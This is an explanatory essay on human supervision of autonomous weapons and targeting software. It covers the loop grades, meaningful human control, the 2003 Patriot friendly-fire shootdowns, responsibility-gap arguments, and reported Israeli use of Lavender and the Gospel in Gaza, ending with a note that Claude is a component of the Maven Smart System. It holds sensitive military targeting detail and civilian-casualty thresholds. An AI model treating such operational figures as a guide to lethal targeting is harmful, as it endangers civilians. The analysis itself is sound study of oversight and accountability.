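# Human Supervision of Autonomous Weapons and the Distribution of Military Power

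## What human supervision of a weapon means, and why it bears on power

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An old and simple example is the naval mine that explodes when a hull touches it, and states agreed on rules for such mines in 1907. Newer examples include radar-guided guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, launchers that protect tanks against rockets, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive on a target when they detect one. People supervise these weapons closely, loosely or not at all, and one person can now oversee many armed machines at once. The degree of supervision bears on who can be held responsible for a death, how many people a commander or government needs in order to use force, and which states grow stronger.

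The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that works to uphold the law of war, describes how autonomous weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. The weapon attacks when the measurements match a stored "target profile", a general description of a kind of target. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where. Such a weapon does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC's definition excludes missiles that steer themselves towards a target a person has already picked, as well as targeting support systems, software that proposes targets to people but does not itself attack.

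States have moved towards much the same definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (the GGE on LAWS), a body of national delegations that meets in Geneva. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates in September 2026, as the group was settling its final wording, that only a system's capability matters, whatever its makers designed it for. A gun with an automatic mode that its crew seldom switches on therefore counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition does not specify what the people around such a weapon do.

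### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers usually describe human supervision in three grades. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. A common example is a drone that fires a missile when its remote pilot pulls a trigger. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a sailor does with a ship's anti-missile gun. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the individual attack once the weapon is activated, as with a land mine. Of these three examples, only the gun and the mine meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

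Militaries use most of today's autonomous weapons cautiously. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene in real time. Mines are the exception, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm they do to civilians.

The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is less firm than the labels suggest. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopaedia entry on autonomous weapons, describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. The commander who switched it on can also switch it off, but the entry treats the difference as one of degree and classes the gun as out of the loop, because a person monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. It classes the US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's anti-missile gun, and Iron Dome, the Israeli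 system that intercepts rockets, the same way. Phalanx has controls that would put a human on the loop, but it acts so fast that the human has almost no time to use them.

### What the grades leave out

The grades record whether a person acts at the moment of attack. People also make decisions much earlier, and these can be strict or lax. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, examines two weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can fly into a chosen area even when nobody knows where a target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar stops emitting. Nobody approves the dive, but people decided beforehand that active enemy radars are lawful targets, put together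 the library, and set how close a match must be.

The SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, has a mode that leaves more to the machine. It learns the characteristics of target types before a strike and compares them with its camera images, using visible features as a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful target. A radar's signal is fairly good evidence of what the radar is, but a vehicle's outline is weaker evidence, so human decisions at the design stage settle less. It therefore helps to ask of any weapon whether a person decides at design, at launch or at each attack, and how much each decision leaves open.

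Units per operator is the number of armed machines one person supervises at a time, and raising it reduces the time available for each decision. If each of *N* drones asks for permission to attack once every *T* minutes, and one operator handles all the requests, the operator has an average of *T*/*N* minutes for each. When *T* is ten minutes, an operator has ten minutes per request with one drone and thirty seconds with twenty. If a careful check takes two minutes, one person can cover five drones at that rate. With more drones, requests pile up or the checks get shorter. (Researchers use the term fan-out for the largest number of machines one person can supervise before performance falls, and a field trial tested it in 2021.) Requests also tend to arrive in bunches during a battle, which leaves less than the average time for many of them.

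Two systems can both have a human in the loop but differ in how much that person knows about the target. In one hypothetical system, a pilot has watched a building through a drone's camera for an hour, knows why the troops nearby want it hit, and can circle once more if something looks odd. In another, an operator supervises twenty drones. The software marks a vehicle as military and displays a still image, a confidence score and a button, and the operator has thirty seconds before the next request. Both people approve every attack, but the pilot could explain afterwards what was in the building and why it was a target, while the operator could say little more than that the score was high. The operator is also at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

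A lower grade of supervision can even give a person more control than a higher one. A sailor on the loop who arms an anti-missile gun only when the sea around the ship is empty may have more influence over who dies than an operator in the loop who has thirty seconds to decide whether to press a button.

### Control or command

The grades do not show whether a person has the information, time and means to make a real decision about the use of force. The term "meaningful human control" is an attempt to name control that meets these conditions. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaigning organisation, and note that by 2014 it was a central theme of the UN talks. The term still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

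Definitions do overlap, though. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw four common elements from earlier reviews:

- Operators need training, and information about the weapon and the situation that they can actually use.
- They need a way to intervene, and enough time to understand what is happening before they do.
- The weapon must behave predictably and reliably, which its makers have to establish by testing.
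- Some system of accountability must cover the weapon from design to retirement.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined control differently, tying it to blame. As Liu and Xu summarise their account, a person controls an outcome only if the process that produced it responds to reasons for and against acting and the person owns that process. A weapon that kept firing whatever its users learned about the target would fail the first condition. A crew that had never understood how its weapon chose targets could hardly be said to own the process, so it would not meet the second. Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon, so a well-understood weapon that acts alone can pass the test, while a hurried operator who approves everything can fail it.

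Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong thing to ask for. They point out that commanders do not control even entirely human forces in this sense. They draw on Australian military doctrine, which treats command as responsibility, authority and accountability together with the work of deciding and leading, and control as a narrower authority over how subordinates carry out orders. Many Western armies profess "mission command", in which the commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this approach to machines. They argue that constant control depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it loses the speed armies want from autonomy.

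Their example is an imagined ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report any route change that adds more than 5% to the journey and to include a recommendation. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway because the overall purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves once the detour is under way.

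That sequence seems right for an ambulance, but with a weapon it would mean that approval came after the attack, too late to protect anybody. Mission command also rests on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues accept does not extend to machines. They would rely instead on testing, certification and limits on the machine's authority. Unlike a machine, a human subordinate can also refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying one. So the command model is best understood as moving the main human decision from each attack back to the order, and making that decision more general.

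Diplomats have settled on wording that allows both views. In September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the Geneva group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The delegates' wording was "control and human judgment", and the United Nations transcript records Turkey saying that it should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

### The law that any weapon must satisfy

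International humanitarian law, the law of war, already covers autonomous weapons. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

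These rules are hard to reduce to a target profile. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed is one only while they use it. The law protects a soldier who is putting down a rifle to surrender but not one who is about to raise it, and the ICRC observes that the two may look alike to a sensor.

The ICRC holds that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so users must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation. That is realistic only under tight limits on targets, duration and area. In his Lieber Institute essay, Sari objects that the duty to check a target concerns the particular object about to be hit. A user who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets still does not know whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or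 an ice-cream van, and when a weapon selects its own targets, only the machine can check. He argues that if no part of the legal assessment could ever pass to a machine, every autonomous weapon would be illegal, which the ICRC does not maintain.

Sari better describes what a Harpy does after launch. The ICRC's limits are still useful on his account, because a machine's check is easier to trust when the only things it can encounter are warships on an otherwise empty sea. Sari and the ICRC still disagree about whether a human must make the legal assessment or only be accountable for it.

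A state is legally responsible for violations by its armed forces. Individuals can be tried for war crimes, though conviction generally requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Under command responsibility, a superior who knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them is also liable. The GGE on LAWS draft states that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but that rule does not guarantee that a guilty person can be found. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be blamed. As a safeguard before any attack, states that have joined the 1977 treaty Additional Protocol I must review the legality of any new weapon. The ICRC argues that they must repeat the review if the weapon's later learning changes how it selects or attacks targets.

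### Three questions about power

The law deals mainly with who is accountable for a strike. Two other questions concern power more directly. The first is how many people must cooperate before someone can use force. A fall in that number is a concentration of force, meaning that fewer people hold armed power. The second is which states gain. This concerns the balance of power, which is the relative military strength of states and what each can therefore compel or resist.

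The amount of human attention that each attack requires could affect all three answers, because all three depend on the same person. When a soldier must approve an attack, a court can question that soldier, the order needs the soldier's cooperation, and the state has to recruit, train and pay the soldier. A thousand armed drones require a thousand pilots if each drone has its own, but only fifty operators if each operator supervises twenty. Each of the fifty knows less about any single target, fifty refusals, rather than a thousand, would ground the whole force, and a country with plenty of factories and few recruits loses one of its handicaps. These effects need not be equally strong. Mechanics, loaders and suppliers still have to turn up for work, and a rival may buy the same drones. Accountability could even improve in one respect, since a complete record of one commander's orders may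 make it easier to establish who gave them, even if that commander knew little about the people the drones killed.

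## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: a crew watching an automatic system

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Soldiers were supervising the weapon both times, and British and American investigators later worked out in some detail why their supervision failed. At about the same time, philosophers began to argue that automatic machines would create a responsibility gap.

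### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station where the crew sits. John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as a psychologist working on the system, and divides an engagement into four steps:

1. The radar detects an object and follows it, and the software classifies this "track" as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else.
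2. The crew adds information from outside the battery and applies the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when it may fire.
3. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches only if an operator authorises it, so there is a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator halts it, so the human is on the loop.
4. The missile steers towards the target, and an operator can still abort it in flight.

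The software classifies each object the radar tracks, partly by how it flies and partly by whether it answers an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a signal, and equipment aboard a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The crew sees the classification as a symbol on a screen and has little else to judge by unless another unit tells them something different.

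Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that once it is on, operators have few points at which they can influence what the system does. The engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles that worked at the edge of space, where misidentification was much less likely. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among many friendly aircraft. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the guidance was to leave the automatic mode off. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews faced Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to handle every step. By Hawley's account, the Army became overconfident after the war, relied on the automatic mode from then on, and cut its crews' training and experience.

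### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to a base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They challenged the track by IFF, got no reply and launched. They followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire on such missiles in self-defence. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

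The inquiry board listed eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered models from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a Tornado beginning its descent. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, and the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous"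 operation, meaning that the battery was working alone. It thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was broken.

The board also criticised how the Army prepared its crews. Patriot soldiers learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed its training, but the training focused on generic threats and neglected both Iraq's actual weapons and false alarms. It encouraged them to fire when they should have used that minute to wait. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

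The ministry's summary describes a crew that decided to launch, which suggests a human in the loop, while Hawley blames the automatic mode for both shootdowns, which suggests a human on the loop. The difference has limited importance, because in either mode the soldiers would have had the same symbol, no IFF reply and the same minute to act.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

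On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the findings of Central Command, the American headquarters responsible for the war. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the operators more confident in the other. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

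Hawley tells the last part differently. In his account, electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

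The two accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, commanders had added a human step, readying the launchers, that could start an attack without anyone choosing to attack. The soldiers who took that step did not have to agree to a launch or even know that one would follow. The two batteries' agreement may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, since interference can mislead more than one radar.

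### Thousands of friends for every enemy

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's overall performance in the war. Patriot performed very well against ballistic missiles. Batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But those nine missiles flew among about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

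With 41,000 friendly flights and only nine missiles, even an excellent classifier produces misleading warnings. If, hypothetically, the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of all warnings would be wrong. A crew that believed every warning would stop the missiles but also fire on friendly aircraft. In the actual war there were eleven engagements, two of which destroyed allied aircraft.

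The panel identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units did not share data reliably, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was also largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. This approach was designed for heavy missile attacks and was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already recommended running the systems manually. The panel also wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

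### Why watching is hard

Hawley doubts that operators can easily provide that control. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley led the study that followed, and he thinks it is close to unreasonable to ask people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably.

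Supervision is difficult partly because staying alert for hours while nothing happens is tiring mental work that few people do well. After a long run of correct results, operators also come to see checking as pointless and do less of it. This is automation bias, and the Army had encouraged it by telling crews to trust Patriot without question. Hawley names misplaced trust as a major contributor to both shootdowns.

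Operators also lose their feel for the system when they seldom control an engagement themselves. They become slower to notice that something is wrong and slower still to work out what to do, and over months they lose basic proficiency. Simulators help only partly, because the situations that most need human judgment are the hardest to rehearse. More automation can require more training, because the operator has to understand both the battle and how the software handles it. The Army instead drilled crews in fixed procedures and moved them to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley concludes that an automatic weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever authority the crew has on paper.

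Hawley draws on long experience and research on automation, but he does not compare matched crews with and without automation, so he cannot measure how much the automatic mode added to the risk. He had described the same dangers in a 1992 working paper, however, and a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him in 2004 that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications and added checks before firing. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

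Closer supervision also weakened missile defence. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own specific approval for every engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop. Hawley still favours a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm a crew that checked each track.

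### Who answered for the deaths

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, but only for failing to abort the missile after launch. The board thought there had been enough evidence at the time to abort it. Hawley calls this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told the *Post* that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

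In response to the shootdowns, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) expressed regret and condolences, and listed new satellite radios, better classification software and revised tactics. The families received an explanation, but no individual bore the blame.

### The responsibility-gap argument

In the year those inquiries reported, Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that outcomes like this would become common. He started from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.

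With most machines, it is clear who is responsible for harm. The operator knows from the maker's instructions how the machine will behave, and can therefore control it. The operator is responsible for harm the machine does while behaving as described, and the maker is responsible if it behaves differently.

Machines that keep learning while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, costing the business a lot of money. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. The mistake was not a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias adds that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do or acts too fast for them. Nobody then has enough control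 to deserve the blame, and he thinks society depends too much on such machines to give them up.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues from this that autonomous weapons should not be used at all. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that no court could try a war crime without a responsible person. He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were not confused. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame.

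The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyer took on the risk. Also, the more autonomous a machine is, the more its choices reflect its own experience, which its programmers did not control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their grown children do.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely inaccurate. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence the attack without determining it, and officers would be punished for a decision they didn't make.

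The remaining option is to hold the machine responsible, which would require being able to punish it. Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move people to sympathy or remorse. No existing weapon is close to being able to suffer in this way. If one ever could, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and armies would lose their main reason for building it.

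Sparrow concludes that using such weapons wrongs either the people they kill or the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too immature to answer for what they do.

He accepts that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, although he expects the speed of combat and weak radio links to push that person out of the decision. Even with approval, he sees a version of the problem whenever the human relies on a computer to identify the target, as a fighter pilot does when acting on icons that mark friend and foe. The Patriot crew was in much the same position, as are officers who approve computer-made target lists.

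### The replies, and the Patriot record

The Patriot shootdowns give little support to the premise about unpredictable machines. Programmers had fixed the system's criteria in advance, so the British board could examine them and explain what was wrong. Hawley foresaw this kind of error eleven years earlier, though not when it would happen. Those who wrote or approved such broad criteria could have chosen narrower ones, so Sparrow's defence of the programmer does not obviously cover them. A weapon that recognised vehicles with a trained neural network would fit Matthias's argument better, because nobody can read its criteria in the same way.

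The record supports the premise about control, at least for the crew. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the information that would have saved it, had a minute to act, and had learned to trust what the screen showed. They could have held fire but had little reason to. This left a gap in responsibility at the control station, which shows that a system does not have to be capable of learning to create one.

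Defenders of command responsibility would place the blame above the crew. A commander controls the operating mode, the crew's training and the airspace in which the battery works, even if not which track the software misclassifies. Patriot's commanders also had warning, since exercises had repeatedly shown that the IFF was unreliable. They would therefore be blamed for taking a known risk, which is a good answer to Sparrow's claim that blaming the officer must be unfair. The legal doctrine fits less well, because these soldiers had committed no crime for a superior to answer for. Mistaken fire on one's own side is ordinarily a matter for military discipline, but no senior officer was disciplined.

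Schulzke gives another reply in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already divides responsibility among its members. The eight factors in the Tornado inquiry seem to fit this account, since they lead to the people who set the classification criteria, wrote the rules of engagement, designed the training, planned the air routes and supplied the aircraft's IFF. Yet each contribution was small, and each person could say that the aircraft would have survived if somebody else had done better. An army can learn what to repair by dividing responsibility in this way, but there is no guarantee that any share is large enough to justify punishment. The same difficulty arises with swarms.

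In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose assigning responsibility in advance. A person taking a prestigious office would agree to answer for what the machines do, even with no other causal link to their actions. Because nobody would have to take the post, this addresses Sparrow's worry that blaming the officer would be unfair. It is less clear that the volunteer would deserve the blame, and the public might be satisfied with the volunteer's agreement and overlook the people who chose the risky settings.

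A state can also accept liability without finding an individual to blame. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. State liability can provide compensation, an explanation and repairs, and the British inquiry gave the Tornado crew's relatives a fairly full account of why the two men died. That meets part of Sparrow's demand, but no person answers for the decision, and state liability may do little to deter the next commander because the treasury pays.

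The last reply is that ordinary weapons already leave such gaps. Sparrow concedes that nobody is to blame for some accidental deaths in war, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result. Friendly fire also has causes largely unrelated to automatic modes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators found the loss entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment. Patriot had much the same problems in 2003. The automatic mode made them more dangerous, because a crew that was badly informed or slow to react could let an attack happen by failing to stop it.

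## Target lists in Gaza: human approval in seconds

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli software proposed targets and a person had to approve each one, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode fired unless somebody stopped it. A human was therefore in the loop, but intelligence officers have described giving that approval after about 20 seconds, following a check that missed the software's most common mistakes.

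The Israeli software is therefore a targeting support system, not an autonomous weapon. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision-support software dates from the 1970s. Early versions used handwritten decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. Critics worry that such software encourages automation bias and also action bias, a preference for acting over waiting. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one system may not apply to another, and the Israeli and American systems differ in what they propose.

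### From a score to a strike

Most public knowledge of the Israeli systems comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. For +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (April 2024), Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with the tools. Abraham says in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his sources are whistleblowers, while others talk openly because they think everything the army did was justified. This second group has little reason to invent faults.

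The officers described a sequence of five steps:

1. Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
2. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At the peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.
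3. An officer checked that the target was a man, sometimes by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women.
4. Other software linked the man to a family home. A program called Where's Daddy? tracked him and alerted an officer when he went in.
5. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a permitted number and chose a bomb. The air force then struck the house, usually at night.

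A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what might raise a score in such a system, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

A second system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, from November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said each target file includes an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill. One former officer said a person looks over the targets before each attack but need not spend much time on them.

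At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists, and officers no longer had to examine the evidence behind a name. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

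Checking the target's sex did little to catch the errors. B. said most errors happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The real number was probably higher, because the army lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short. Israel also estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If the list was 90% correct, it contained 33,300 militants, so Lavender would have had to find every Hamas member and at least 3,300 members of Islamic Jihad, which is unlikely.

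The number of people who died because of a Lavender score is unknown. The magazine puts it in the thousands, but its sources disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with general approval coming only two weeks into the war.

### The military's account

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In its full reply, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it says it has no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It says its directives require an analyst to verify independently that each target is lawful, and commanders to weigh military advantage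 against civilian harm for each strike. It also denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Both accounts could be partly true, because much of the reply concerns what the directives require, while the officers described what they did. The denial about prediction is harder to accept because, in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. He added that people make the final decisions.

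It is harder for outsiders to establish whether analysts carried out independent checks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. It still judges from the available evidence that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

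### How many reviewers a target list needs

The number of reviewers an army needs equals the number of proposals per day times the minutes a proper check takes, divided by the minutes each reviewer works per day. The Israeli military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. The figures below assume each reviewer works an eight-hour shift.

| Time per check | Reviewers needed for 430 proposals a day |
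|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1, for less than a third of a shift |
| 10 minutes | 9 |
| 1 hour | 54 |
| 8 hours | 430 |

These are minimums, because reviewers also have to check the proposals they reject. Even so, the army could probably have spent an hour on each target, though probably not a full day, because the target division it created in 2019 had hundreds of officers and soldiers.

B.'s workload also suggests that the number of names does not fully explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each. He said he did dozens of these checks a day. Even 60 would take only 20 minutes, and an eight-hour shift would allow eight minutes for each. He presumably had other duties, but the procedure required him to confirm only that the target was male. Another officer defended this limited check, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and that the army accepted the margin of error.

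*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the lists could have been a useful starting point if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate every name and location. More time would help only if those analysts had other evidence to consult. They might reread the phone records behind the score for an hour and still not learn that the phone had changed hands.

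### What the software changed and what commanders changed

In earlier wars, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it could kill at home even if civilians were nearby. An officer had to cross-check the evidence against him and find out where he lived and when he was home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders extended the category to every member of Hamas's armed wing. The army then turned to Lavender because its staff could not investigate tens of thousands of people by hand.

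Commanders also decided to strike these men at home, and to use unguided bombs on the junior ones to save more expensive weapons. Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. For some senior militant commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths. By contrast, Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike that might kill 15 civilians.

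As a rough calculation, suppose the air force bombs the homes of 1,000 men whom Lavender has marked, with a 10% error rate and a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike. About 100 of the men are not militants. If the software made no errors, those men and their households would not be bombed, but the limit would still allow up to 13,500 civilian deaths in the other 900 strikes. Many strikes would kill fewer civilians than the limit allows, but the deaths it permits could still far outnumber those caused by the software's errors.

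The software removed a practical restraint on bombing, the shortage of targets. Intelligence sources said that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 its new system produced 100 a day. "Because of the system, the targets never end," one officer said of the later war. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* argues that people remained responsible for the policy, while the software let them carry it out faster and on a larger scale. Under the same permissive rules, the army would have killed fewer people if analysts had still needed days to find each target.

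Automation also let the army choose whom to kill with the cooperation of fewer people. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Investigating them by hand would have taken many analysts, any of whom might have objected. The air force still needed pilots and ground crews to carry out the strikes.

### AI-supported targeting in the war against Iran

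When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the United States used a different targeting support system, the Maven Smart System. Made by the American company Palantir, it combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google designed to help analysts search video and left in 2018. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is one component of the Maven Smart System. Defense One (2026) cautions against mistaking Claude, as used at Central Command, for the whole system.

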